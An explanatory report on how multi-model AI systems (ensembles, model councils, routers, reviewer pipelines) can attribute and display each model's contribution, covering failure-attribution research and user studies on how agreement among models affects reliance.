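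They also found that reruns can go wrong unnoticed. They saved 24 states partway through tasks in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random, then resumed exact copies of them. The copies departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The copies of each state always agreed with one another, so comparing reruns only with other reruns would have hidden the problem. The saved states lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. The experiment used a fixed script and no language model. A builder who calls a model through a provider's service may not be able to control its randomness, which is a good reason to compare many runs that include every answer with many that leave one out.

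### Asking the synthesiser for its sources

The simplest method is to tell the synthesiser to name the model behind each claim as it writes. The synthesiser generates these names in the same way as the rest of the text, so nothing ensures that they match whatever influenced the wording. For example, it might credit the release advice to B, although B's answer never mentions a release.

A program can catch an invented attribution of that kind if the synthesiser has to supply a quotation. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) does this for summaries of several documents. Models tend to miscount and invent passages when they have to give a passage's exact position, so the system requires a word-for-word quotation instead. It searches the source for the quotation with ordinary text matching and drops the claim if it finds no match. A match proves that the passage exists, but the passage may not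 support the claim. For example, C's sentence "The new retry code has no tests" would pass the check even if the synthesiser attached it to the claim that the tests cover everything.

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) sets a stricter test. A set of passages counts as the source of an answer only if the same model, given those passages alone, produces an equivalent answer. For the claim about refunds, A's answer and B's answer would each pass, so the test wouldn't show which one the synthesiser used.

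Source labels can also get lost in a longer chain of models. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation* checks at every hand-off whether an agent has kept the claim's source, evidence, support status and history, but it calculates the success rate for each stage separately. If each of three stages kept 90% of the labels complete and the losses were independent, only about 73% would still be complete after all three.

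### Recording edits

When one model drafts and another reviews, the system can save the draft and the final version and compare them. The comparison shows exactly which words changed, including deletions, which aren't visible in the final text.

The number of changed words is a poor measure of a reviewer's contribution. If a draft says that the tests cover all the new code and the reviewer adds "except retries", those two words change a factual claim. A reviewer that polishes every sentence may change hundreds of words without changing any facts. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes a reviewing model that examines a draft and then generates an improved report. Comparing the draft and the new report word by word can mark almost everything as changed, so it is better to trace the final claims back to the draft. Neither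 method shows why the reviewer made a change, or which claims it checked and left alone.

| Method | What it establishes | What it shows about B's dropped warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tracing | Which answers contain a claim | The omission, if someone also checks the answers against the text |
| Regeneration without B | How often a claim appears with and without B's answer | Nothing, unless the warning appears in some of the runs |
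| Synthesiser's own report | Which sources the synthesiser names | Nothing, unless the prompt asks for rejected points |
| Edit record | Which words changed after the draft | A deletion, if the warning was in the draft |

Claim tracing is the best default for a display because it needs only one run and users can check a match by opening the saved answer. Regeneration is more useful to the builder, who can use it on a sample of questions to test whether a model affects what the synthesiser writes.

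### Finding the agent that caused a failure

When a jointly produced answer is wrong, developers want to know which agent caused the mistake. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a dataset called Who&When to test whether language models can identify that agent. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each one, human experts marked the agent responsible and its decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The three annotators each spent 23 to 31 hours on this and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels.

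Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It was best at finding the agent at fault when it read the whole log at once, with 53.5% accuracy, and best at finding the faulty step when it read one step at a time, with 14.2% accuracy, compared with an average of about 12% for random guessing. The results were more useful when combined across many cases. For the one hand-built system in the data, every method identified the agent that the experts had blamed most often. So a statement such as "most failures start with the web-browsing agent" may be reliable even when the blame assigned in a single case isn't.

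Part of the difficulty came from the logs, which recorded what each agent wrote but not what it had been given to read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers cannot reliably assign blame in at least 21% of the Who&When cases for this reason. On 220 new failures with complete logs, their best method without reruns identified the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and system descriptions, those figures fell to about 54% and 17%. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised accuracy on the step from 30.3% to 33.3%. Saving each model's prompt along with its answer would therefore make failures easier to trace later.

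Chen and colleagues also assign blame by a different rule. If one agent invents a fact and a later fact-checking agent misses it, they blame the checker, because the system could still have recovered until then. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the blame would normally go to the agent that invented the fact. Blame, like credit for a score, depends on the chosen rule, so a display that names the agent at fault should state the rule.

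Later methods do much better on Who&When. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used information from which earlier steps, then follows suspicious steps forwards and backwards through that map. In one failure, a browsing agent retrieved a correct film ranking, an assistant overlooked one film in it, and a later step reported five films instead of six. Tracing the wrong count back through the map leads to the assistant's misreading. With three recent language models, the method identified the agent responsible in 68.5 to 72.3% of cases and the step where the error occurred in 48.9 to 52.7%. Some of the gain comes from using newer models. When given the whole log at once, as in the original study, the same models identified the agent in about 62% of cases, but the step in only 15 to 18%.

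Finding the step where the error occurred is still harder than finding the responsible agent on this dataset, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports this for every method it compares. Even in Deng and colleagues' best result, the method picks the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases. That accuracy may be enough to show a developer where to look first, but it is too low to justify a label telling users that a named model made the mistake. All these methods also require a known failure, and someone deciding whether to trust an answer doesn't yet know whether it is wrong.

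Scores are higher on a newer dataset, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's creators made 12,326 failures by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. On 300 of these, Deng and colleagues' method found the step with the error in 76 to 80% of cases. However, inserted errors can be easy to spot from their wording alone. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that looks at one step at a time, without comparing it with the rest of the run. In the two systems that record the agents' reasoning, it found 95 to 100% of the inserted errors. Language models trained on the labels from one of these systems scored almost 100%, then lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error. Models without that training lost at most 9 points, so the problem mainly affects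 methods that learn from the dataset. Results on natural failures are still a safer guide to how well a method will work in practice.

### "Experts" inside a single model

Many large language models use a design called a mixture of experts, in which some layers contain many small networks, the experts, and a routing component that sends each token to a few of them. Each chosen expert turns one list of numbers into another, and the model combines the resulting lists and passes them to the next layer. Despite the name, no expert produces its own answer to the question, so there are no separate opinions to show. This internal routing differs from sending a whole request to one of several complete models.

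A display could still report which experts were active, but people would struggle to make sense of it. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that are active whatever the subject, and cites earlier work in which routing matched human subject areas only weakly. *RouterInterp* (2026) raises the possibility that one expert responds to a collection of small, unrelated topics. It introduces a method for describing in plain language what makes the model select each expert. These descriptions scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE-1B-7B, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for descriptions based on single words. People can therefore understand part of the routing, but these results don't support a label such as "legal expert".

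*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds that neurons inside the experts in mixture-of-experts models respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in ordinary networks, and that the difference grows as the model uses a smaller proportion of its experts for each token. This may help researchers who study how such models work, but it doesn't give users a second opinion, because the experts are all parts of one model that produces one answer.

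## Choosing what the display shows

A builder who has saved every component answer and calculated each model's contribution can still fit only a little of this information on a screen. The main forms of display suit different questions, and all of them are easy to misread.

| Form | What users can learn from it | What it leaves out | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution bars | How far each model moved the combined score | Whether the move made the score more accurate | A long bar means a reliable model |
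| Vote count | How many models chose each result | Their reasons, and how close each came to the other result | Five votes are five independent checks |
| Spread of predictions | How far apart the models' scores are | Errors that the models share | The true value lies inside the spread |
| Grid of each model's errors | Which mistakes each model made on past cases | Whether it is making one of them now | A model that is usually right on such cases is right this time |
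| Table of agreements and differences | Which points the answers share or dispute | The reasoning behind each point | The models have verified whatever they agree on |
| Full answers side by side | What each model wrote by itself | Which parts the synthesiser used | The better-written answer is more accurate |
| Label naming the model that answered | Which model wrote the text | Why the system chose it | The system chose the best model for the question |

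Only contribution bars show each model's calculated contribution. Spreads and side-by-side answers show the models' separate outputs, while vote counts and comparison tables show how far the models agree. An error grid shows past performance, and a label only identifies a model.

### Bars, votes and spreads

In the loan example, the Shapley values were +33.75 percentage points for A, +13.75 for B and −17.5 for C. They add up to the difference between the applicant's 60% risk and the usual 30%. A waterfall chart can show these values, with each bar starting where the last one ended. The loan officer would see the risk climb from 30% to 63.75% with A and to 77.5% with B, then fall to 60% with C. But the officer could easily mistake 77.5% for the risk without C, which is 72.5%. Bars that all start from zero avoid this mistake, and a line of text can give the total.

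Colour can mislead too. If C's bar is green because C lowered the risk, the officer may conclude that C is the good model, although nobody knows yet whether the applicant will repay. Labels such as "raised the risk" and "lowered the risk" are safer. If the officer only wants to know how much C mattered, one sentence can replace the chart: "Without model C, the risk would be 72.5%."

Vote counts are just as short, but they can contradict the result. Suppose A and B each estimate another applicant's risk at 0.51, and C estimates it at 0.10. With the same weights as before, the combined risk is 0.428. The lender refuses applicants at 0.50 or more, so it approves this one. A panel that reads "2 of 3 models would refuse" is accurate, but next to an approval it looks like a fault in the system. It doesn't show that A's and B's estimates were just above the cutoff while C's was far below it.

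Vote counts work best in systems that combine outputs by voting. Even then, a display that shows "3 of 5" should also explain what happened with the other two models, since a model that timed out is different from one that voted no.

Showing the spread of scores preserves information that is lost in a count. The lender can draw each model's score as a dot on a line from 0 to 100% and mark the combined score. The first applicant's dots are at 10%, 60% and 80%. If all three models had put the risk at 60%, the combined score would have been the same, but an officer might reasonably look more closely at the application on which the models disagreed.

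Users can easily mistake a narrow spread for certainty. If the three models learned from the same old loan records, they could agree closely about someone in a new kind of job and all be wrong. The builder should call the dots "the models' scores" and avoid words such as "range" and "confidence", which suggest that the truth lies between the outer dots.

In *Opportunities and Challenges of Model Multiplicity in Interactive Software Systems*, Luyten, Eerlings and colleagues argue for showing users several models that are about equally accurate but work differently inside. They think this would promote trust by showing that several "expert advisors" have vetted a decision. They also warn that conflicting results may confuse users and erode trust, and that an overview of the models' predictions gets cumbersome when there are many possible results. This is a position paper, and it doesn't test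 either claim about trust on users. Vetting is also a weak reason to show a vote count if the models' errors are correlated.

### Error grids for builders

A confusion matrix is a grid with a row for each true answer and a column for each predicted answer. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal, and a dark cell anywhere else marks a common mistake. In a grid for handwritten digits, dark cells might show that a model confuses 3 with 8. Two models with the same overall accuracy can have very different grids, which is a good reason to combine them.

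*EnsembleMatrix* (Talbot, Lee and colleagues, 2009) describes a tool that uses these grids to help people build ensembles. A large grid shows the errors of the current ensemble, and small grids show those of each component model. The builder changes the weights by moving a point inside a polygon that has a model at each corner, and the large grid updates immediately. The builder can also split the possible answers into groups and choose different weights for each group.

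Seven people from a software company tried the tool, one of them in a pilot. Their task was to combine eight existing models that sort photographs into 101 categories. Five participants went on to seek the highest accuracy they could, averaging 87.8% on photographs held back for testing. The best single models reached about 65%, a majority vote reached 72%, and the best published combination had reached 87.82%.

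It is hard to tell how much the grids helped, because participants could also watch the accuracy figure change as they moved the weights. The researchers reached 87.3% accuracy by adjusting only the weights. Some participants felt that they hadn't learned much about the models. Talbot and colleagues attribute this partly to participants expecting the tool to explain specific mistakes, which it wasn't designed to do.

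The study also found that people comparing two grids sometimes assumed both had the same order. The tool actually sorted each grid separately, to put the categories a model confused next to each other. Displays for users can cause a similar mistake if model B appears on the left for one question and on the right for the next, so each model should keep its position and colour.

*StackGenVis* (2020) presents a later tool for stacking, a method in which a further model learns how to combine the component models' outputs. The tool's linked views of the data, algorithms and models help builders find models that are diverse as well as accurate. Its evaluation consists of worked examples and expert interviews, so it provides evidence about what builders find useful, but not about whether end users would trust the resulting ensemble.

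Builders and users need different displays because they have different information and make different decisions. A builder has thousands of past cases with known answers and is deciding which models to keep. The loan officer has one applicant and no known answer, and usually can't change the models. An officer might still benefit from one fact from the grid, such as "Model B often overestimates the risk for self-employed applicants", if the system shows it only for those applicants.

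### Early displays tested with users

Researchers tested user displays on recommender systems long before people could compare chatbots. *TasteWeights* (Bostandjiev, O'Donovan and Höllerer, 2012) describes a hybrid recommender, which combines several sources of suggestions. The system recommended music using Facebook friends with similar tastes, related Wikipedia articles, and Twitter accounts with expertise in the user's favourite bands.

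The screen had three columns. The left column listed bands the user already liked, the middle listed the friends, articles and experts connected with them, and the right listed the recommendations. Each source had its own colour, and coloured lines showed where every recommendation came from. Users could move sliders to change the weight of a band, a friend or a whole source, and the recommendations changed as they did.

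The opacity of the box around each source showed its weight. But in the version that the researchers chose for the sliders, a source's weight was a poor guide to its contribution, because the system multiplied a band's weighted score by the number of sources that recommended it. If each source has a weight of 1/3, a band that scores 0.6 with a single source gets a final score of 0.2, while a band that scores 0.3 with each of two sources gets 0.4. Removing one of those two sources would lower the second band's score to 0.1, so each source's leave-one-out effect is 0.3, three times its term in the weighted sum. The coloured lines showed which sources had recommended a band, but not how much their agreement had raised its score.

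In the main study, 32 people rated recommendations from nine versions of the system. On a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list, the full display with sliders scored 7.54. The same method without sliders scored about 6.0, and the single sources scored between 3.5 and 4.4. Bostandjiev and colleagues concede that the comparison with the full display wasn't fair, because participants could watch the recommendations change as they adjusted the sliders. Participants reported that the system helped them understand their recommendations, but the study can't separate the effect of seeing the sources from that of controlling them.

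In *User Preferences for Hybrid Explanations*, Kouki, Schaffer and colleagues (2017) studied displays without user controls. They showed 200 people 13 mock-ups in which a system recommended a restaurant, Crudo, to a fictional user, Mary. Some versions listed reasons in English, such as "Mary's friends Cindy and Josh like Crudo", others used logical rules or diagrams, and one gave no explanation. Participants rated how clear and convincing each version was and whether they would enjoy using it.

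Every English explanation did better than no explanation, but adding the weight of each reason made no significant difference. Venn diagrams, whose overlapping circles show which items several sources share, did better than the other diagrams and five of the seven English versions, but they are difficult to draw for more than three sources. Columns joined by lines, the layout *TasteWeights* used, did significantly worse than Venn diagrams. People's ratings of the columns depended heavily on their familiarity with data visualisation, so a builder who works with charts every day may be a poor judge of which display is clear.

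Participants in that study only rated pictures, and the recommendation wasn't meant for them. *Generating and Understanding Personalized Explanations in Hybrid Recommender Systems* (Kouki, Schaffer and colleagues, 2019) tested real recommendations on 198 users of the music site last.fm. In one task, each participant saw the same recommended artist several times, with a different reason each time. Reasons based on similar artists were more persuasive than reasons based on friends or popularity. In the restaurant study, people had ranked reasons based on friends and on similar customers above reasons based on similar restaurants, so preferences about explanations may not carry over from one product to another.

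The recommended artist stayed the same while the reasons changed, so a more persuasive reason made the recommendation more convincing without making it any better. A builder shouldn't count that kind of increase in trust as a success. These two studies also tested reasons drawn from one probabilistic model with several sources of data. Participants didn't see separate outputs from several models or a calculation of how much each source had changed the result.

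The early display most like a contribution bar was an equation in Relevance Tuner+, which recommended people to meet at academic conferences. The equation showed the percentage that each of five recommendation methods contributed. *Explaining recommendations in an interactive hybrid social recommender* (Tsai and Brusilovsky, 2019) tested it with 33 people, alongside five displays that each explained a single method. According to a summary by Kouki and colleagues, participants rated a diagram of shared words and a graph of co-authors highest, and used the explanations less than the sliders for changing the weights. The explanations made the system seem easier to explain, but people felt less in control of it.

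In *The effects of controllability and explainability in a social recommender system*, Tsai and Brusilovsky distinguish between explaining how a system merges its sources and explaining what each source recommends. The same distinction applies to the loan officer's display. A contribution bar can show how much C lowered the combined risk estimate, but the officer would need an explanation of C's own prediction to see why C put the risk at only 10%.

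### Comparison tables and full answers

Companies now offer displays that compare different models' long written answers. Perplexity, an AI search company, introduced its Model Council in February 2026. According to Mint, the user picks three models, each answers the same question separately, and a synthesiser arranges the results in a table. CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem* gives Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 as examples of the models available at launch. Microsoft followed in March with Council and Critique, which the post by gauravanand describes as broadly available within Microsoft's Frontier early-access programme.

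| | Perplexity Model Council | Microsoft Council | Microsoft Critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the models work | Three models answer separately | An OpenAI model and an Anthropic model write separate reports | One model drafts, and another reviews and improves the report |
| What a further model adds | A table of agreements, differences and unique points | A cover letter with the main findings, agreements, differences and unique points | Nothing |
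| What the user can read | The table and all three answers | The cover letter and both reports | The final report |

Both councils give users separate opinions and an agreement report, which is also written by a language model. In Microsoft's version, a "judge" model writes the report, and the post by gauravanand doesn't identify the judge. Most people will probably read the report first, so the judge may influence them more than either of the named models that wrote the opinions. A judge from the same family as one of those models might also favour that model's framing of the question, and users can't allow for this if they don't know which model the judge is.

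A comparison table for the payment code might look like this:

| Point | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to merge? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do refunds round correctly? | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Do the tests cover all the new code? | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
| Does the code log email addresses? | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |

The table needs a separate "not mentioned" entry. Without it, a developer could think that C had checked how refunds round, or that A had looked for logged email addresses and found none. C's warning about a double charge is the best reason not to merge, but it is missing from the table because the first row reduces C's answer to "No". A better entry would be "No, because a retry could charge a customer twice".

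Both companies highlight points that only one model made, and the usual names for these, such as "unique insights", overstate their value. B's warning about email addresses is unique, but so is any fact that one model invented. A neutral label such as "only B mentions this" prompts the developer to check the point without suggesting that it is valuable. Agreement needs similar caution, because if A and B both read an outdated comment in the code, they could agree that refunds round correctly when they don't.

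Full answers let users see the reasoning that the table leaves out, and they are the only way to check whether the table is accurate. But users then have to judge between two or three polished texts, often on a subject they know little about. They may naturally prefer the longer answer, or the one that supports what they already thought. The developer could compare the answers about the payment code by checking the retry code itself, but there may be nothing so easy to check in an investment report.

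It makes sense for the display to begin with the main disagreement and each side's reasons, and to link each point to its source passage. Perplexity claims that its table lets people take in the main points quickly and check the details if they want. Mint's report has no user data on whether people actually open the answers.

Critique is harder to inspect. According to gauravanand, the reviewer checks how reliable the sources are, whether the report is complete, and whether every key claim has evidence, without becoming "a second author". gauravanand doesn't mention any way to see the original draft or the reviewer's objections. If the reviewer removed a claim because its source was poor, a reader of the final report wouldn't know, and might find the claim in a web search and add it back. A short list of the main corrections would help more than a record of every edited word.

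In Microsoft's own tests on 100 research tasks, Critique's reports scored higher than those from the single-model version of Researcher, by 2.58 points for factual accuracy, 3.33 for breadth and depth, and 3.04 for presentation. GPT-5.2 graded the reports, so an OpenAI model was judging a system that includes OpenAI models. Microsoft also claims that the reviewer's strict standard for evidence strengthens trust in the report, but its post includes no data on whether users trust the reports or rely on them appropriately.

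### Labels for routed answers

When a router sends a question to a single model, a label such as "answered by model B" is usually the most useful display. Each answer should have its own label. Suppose the developer's first question about the payment code goes to a large model, and a short follow-up, "So can I merge it?", goes to a smaller one. If a single label at the top of the screen names the large model, the developer will credit it with the smaller model's answer about merging. If that label changes to the smaller model and nothing in the conversation marks the switch, the developer may think the smaller model wrote the earlier analysis too.

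A note beside the follow-up avoids both mistakes. It might read, "Model B answered this message. Model A wrote the answer above." Model B may also have read the first answer and repeated its conclusion, so its agreement doesn't count as a second opinion. To get one, the system would have to send Model B the original question without Model A's answer.

A router may choose a model because of cost, speed or a fault in the preferred model, but people may also assume that the router chose the most capable one. The reason for the choice affects how much the user learns from the label. If the label reads "Model B answered because model A was unavailable", the developer might reasonably wait and ask A later. The developer can object to "Model B answered because this looked like a simple question" if the question isn't simple. The system should take the reason from the router's own record, since a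 language model asked to explain the choice afterwards may invent one.

In a cascade, naming only the last model leaves out the earlier models' rejected answers, which may contain a warning that the final answer lacks. A builder should save them all, but the user normally needs to know only whether an earlier model gave a materially different answer.

A setting's name can hide that more than one model produced an output. In Microsoft's Researcher, gauravanand explains, Critique is the default when the user leaves the model picker on "Auto", so two companies' models may have produced an "Auto" report. The models used can also depend on an organisation's administrator, who must allow access to Anthropic's models before anyone there can use Claude in Researcher, according to Microsoft's help page for Model Council. Each report's label should therefore name the models that took part and their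 roles, such as "drafted by" and "reviewed by".

### Named or anonymous models

Model names are useful if users can act on them. A developer who learns that two of three models come from the same supplier can give less weight to agreement between those two. Names also let users report a model's recurring mistakes and ask the same model a question again. The saved record should include each model's exact version for later checks, because a supplier can release several models under similar names.

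But a user's opinion of a well-known name may have little to do with how the model performs on the task. In the *TasteWeights* study, participants rated Facebook as the most useful source of recommendations, 9.7% above Wikipedia, although Wikipedia's recommendations were slightly more accurate. Bostandjiev and colleagues suggest that people may favour recommendations from friends they trust. The evidence is weak, since the difference in accuracy between the sources wasn't statistically significant, and the last.fm study found that reasons based on friends were less persuasive than reasons based on similar artists.

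Anonymous labels such as "Model A" reduce this problem if each label always refers to the same model. If the system shuffles the labels for every question, users can't learn from experience that Model A tends to miss issues with retries. Labels that suggest a rank, such as "primary model" and "backup model", reintroduce a form of the problem.

Most of the lender's officers would find a description of each model's evidence more helpful than the supplier's name. Labels such as "based on bank transactions" and "based on past loans" would help an officer see why the models might disagree about an applicant with plenty of income who has never borrowed. General-purpose chat models have no such clear division of labour, so the builder could label their answers A, B and C and put the names one click away. Users could then read the arguments before seeing the brands, and still check whether two of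 the answers came from the same company.

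## How people respond when the models agree or disagree

Vote counts, comparison tables and side-by-side answers all show users whether the models agree. In the experiments so far, people's decisions have varied much more with whether the models agree than with the number of models. But agreement is good evidence that an answer is right only if the models make different mistakes, and language models from different companies often make the same ones.

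### One, three or five models

Tsuchiya and Baba ran the most detailed experiment on this, with panels of one, three or five decision trees. Because people saw the trees as separate advisors, the results apply most directly to displays of separate opinions and only loosely to contribution bars.

The researchers recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, 260 for the main study and 88 for a follow-up. Each person worked on one of three tasks: predicting whether an American in about 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. Everyone judged 50 profiles. Each tree was right on 35 of them (70%), while people averaged 64% before seeing any advice.

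Participants read the predictions one at a time, each with a short explanation written by GPT-4o, and had to pick out the features each explanation mentioned. Outside the experiment, few people read five explanations that carefully, so the vote count alone may matter more.

In the income task, people with three models got 73.7% right on average, compared with 70.6% for people with one. In the dating task, the median was 68% with three models and 64% with one. Both differences were statistically significant. Five models were not significantly better than one in either task, though the dating result was close to significant (p = 0.064). For recidivism, the number of models made no significant difference (p = 0.104).

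These gains are modest. Someone who copied a single tree on every profile would have got 70% right, which is better than the median dating participant did with three. If the trees' errors had been independent, following the majority of three would have been right 78% of the time. The results also don't show that five models are worse than three, because each group had only about 30 people and the study could easily have missed a real difference.

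Panel size had little effect on reliance. Neither RAIR (how often people switched to right advice after a wrong first answer) nor RSR (how often they kept a right answer against wrong advice) differed significantly between panel sizes in any task. People also reported little pressure from the larger panels, with average ratings below 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6.

### Unanimous and split panels

The split within a panel made much more difference. These are the results for people who saw three models, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 6 and reliance measured against the majority's answer:

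| Task | Split | RAIR | RSR | Confidence before advice | Confidence after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3–0 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 3.90 | 4.41 |
| Income | 2–1 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 3.47 | 3.26 |
| Recidivism | 3–0 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| Recidivism | 2–1 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 3.69 | 3.46 |
| Dating | 3–0 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 3.86 | 4.26 |
| Dating | 2–1 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 3.58 | 3.36 |

In every task, people followed a unanimous panel more often than a split one, whether the advice was right or wrong. Their confidence rose after unanimous advice and fell after split advice. The differences were largest in the income task, where RAIR almost doubled and RSR fell by about two thirds when the panel was unanimous.

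With five models, the majority could also be 4–1 or 3–2:

| Task | Split | RAIR | RSR | Confidence before advice | Confidence after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 5–0 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 4.16 | 4.59 |
| Income | 4–1 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 3.65 | 3.87 |
| Income | 3–2 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 3.79 | 3.17 |
| Recidivism | 5–0 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 3.57 | 3.91 |
| Recidivism | 4–1 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 3.61 | 3.62 |
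| Recidivism | 3–2 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 3.54 | 3.13 |
| Dating | 5–0 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 3.81 | 4.30 |
| Dating | 4–1 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 3.50 | 3.65 |
| Dating | 3–2 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 3.35 | 3.21 |

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that a single dissenting model reduces the pressure to conform, but the evidence is mixed. Going from 5–0 to 4–1 made people significantly less likely to switch to the majority's answer in the recidivism and dating tasks, but not in the income task. It didn't significantly raise RSR in any of them, so a lone dissenter did not reliably help people hold on to right answers. Confidence didn't fall at 4–1 either.

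When the five models split 3–2 and the majority was correct, participants switched to its answer less often than other participants switched to a correct answer from a single model. The single-model group's switching rates (RAIR) were 0.59, 0.36 and 0.42 in the three tasks. The panel's advice improved accuracy in all three tasks when the models split 4–1, but in none when they split 3–2.

The researchers also say that unanimity leads to overreliance, a description that fits the income task best. People who first disagreed with a unanimous panel of three switched to its answer in 84% of cases, but ended up right in only 57%. If the panel was right in a share q of those disagreements, the figures in the table give 0.90q + 0.21(1 − q) = 0.57, so q is about 0.52. This estimate is rough because it combines averages across participants, but it suggests that the unanimous panel was right only about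 half the time when someone disagreed with it, so switching barely helped. Accuracy on the unanimous income profiles indeed didn't improve after the advice. Tsuchiya and Baba think this was because people were already doing well on those profiles, which would also be a reason to take their disagreement seriously.

In the other two tasks, people may not have followed unanimous panels enough. When all five models were right, participants who had started wrong still rejected the advice about a third of the time. After disagreeing with a unanimous panel of five, participants ended up right in 67% of recidivism cases and 62% of dating cases, compared with 45% and 38% after disagreeing with a 3–2 majority.

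### Did agreement change people's decisions?

Tsuchiya and Baba assigned people to panel sizes at random, but they didn't control when the models agreed, and the profiles the models agreed on were probably easier. Before seeing any advice, participants with three models were more confident about the income profiles on which their panel was unanimous (3.90, against 3.47 for the rest). The dating task shows a similar gap.

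Easier profiles could raise RAIR even if people ignored how many models agreed. Someone who gets an easy profile wrong has often just misread it, so any advice that prompts a second look will help. But in the recidivism task, RAIR was 0.54 for unanimous profiles and 0.31 for split ones, even though initial confidence was almost the same for both. Perceived difficulty is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

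The explanations are another possible cause. A unanimous panel of three gave people three arguments for one answer and none for the other. A split panel always included an argument for the minority's answer, and people may have responded to that argument rather than to the vote.

The RSR figures for unanimous panels are also unreliable, because they include only profiles that all the models got wrong and the participant initially got right. Most participants saw few of these. The standard deviations for panels of three range from 0.36 to 0.51, on a scale of 0 to 1.

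The same data could support a better test. The researchers drew each participant's trees at random from a pool of at least 30, so for the same profile, some participants would have seen a unanimous panel and others a split one. Comparing those participants would hold the profile's difficulty constant. The published tests instead compare each person's average on unanimous profiles with their average on split ones.

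Elahi (2023), in *A User-Centric Exploration of Transparency, Explanations, and Trust*, found a similar pattern with a more varied ensemble, which combined five kinds of model, including a neural network and a decision tree. Participants assessed cars, then saw predictions from single models or from the ensemble, sometimes with explanations of which features mattered. The level of agreement within the ensemble significantly affected what people did, while the explanations had little effect on trust. Explanations alone are therefore less likely to account for Tsuchiya and Baba's results. But difficulty could also explain Elahi's finding, unless the cars the models disagreed on were no harder to judge than the others.

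### Evidence or social pressure

People could follow a majority because they think it is more likely to be right (informational influence) or because they feel uncomfortable disagreeing with it (normative influence). A display that gives users better information about the models' errors could correct a mistaken belief that the majority is more likely to be right, but it might not reduce the discomfort.

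Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, found only the second kind. They analysed data from 93 people who discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots. The chatbots took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. They used the same arguments in every condition, dividing them among the chatbots when there was more than one.

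When the chatbots disagreed with them, people in the three-chatbot group moved 0.51 points towards the chatbots' view on a six-point scale, while people with one chatbot moved 0.16 points away from its view. The five-chatbot group didn't change its opinions significantly more than the single-chatbot group, which Song and colleagues attribute to people resisting obvious pressure. People with five chatbots reported feeling more need to agree than people with one, but not significantly more informational influence. A host chatbot also announced when the others agreed, and one participant said this briefly made them feel like an outsider.

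Song and colleagues suggest that people see several AI agents as running on the same system and so treat their agreement as repetition. Tsuchiya and Baba call their own results an important counterexample. Their tasks had right answers, and some participants wrote that a majority seemed more likely to be correct. In two of the nine combinations of task and panel size, people who rated the AI as more intelligent also switched to its answers more often.

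The two studies are easier to reconcile than this suggests. Song and colleagues' extra chatbots added no arguments, so they gave people no new information, while Tsuchiya and Baba's extra trees each added a prediction and an explanation. Neither study measures the two kinds of influence well. Song and colleagues' example of an informational question is whether the agents' opinion influenced the participant's decision, but someone who gave in to pressure could also answer yes. In their main study, Tsuchiya and Baba tested 18 correlations between people's impressions and their switching. Three were significant, compared with about one expected by chance.

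Making the models seem more human didn't add much pressure. The follow-up to Tsuchiya and Baba's main study gave the three trees names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone, but neither accuracy nor reliance changed significantly. In the dating task, though, people rated these advisors as more helpful for completing the work with less effort.

Just seeing the separate predictions can also increase reliance. *One Versus Many* (Taudien, Schiffels and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 192 people, who saw an ensemble's prediction either alone or with the individual predictions behind it. People gave the ensemble's prediction more weight when they could also see the individual ones. This is the closest experiment here to a display that adds separate opinions to a combined output, and random assignment makes its causal claim much stronger than the one about agreement.

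Taudien and colleagues connect their result with naive diversification, the habit of spreading choices evenly over the available options. Someone who weights every number on the screen equally would give half the weight to a single ensemble prediction and half to their own estimate. If the screen also shows five individual predictions, their own estimate would get only one seventh of the weight. The user would then move much closer to the ensemble's prediction, even though it is no more accurate than before.

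People may favor a combined forecast even without seeing any predictions. In *Algorithmic Crowd Wisdom*, a conference poster by Xue (2024), 89 people imagined getting a forecast of their risk of heart disease. They rated the average of ten AI experts as more accurate than a single AI or human expert, although nobody had told them whether the ten made different mistakes.

### What three matching answers are worth

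Suppose three models each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 34.3% of questions (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and all wrong on 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). They therefore agree on 37% of questions, and their shared answer is right on 93% of those (34.3 ÷ 37).

If the three models always give the same answer, agreement adds nothing, and they are right 70% of the time.

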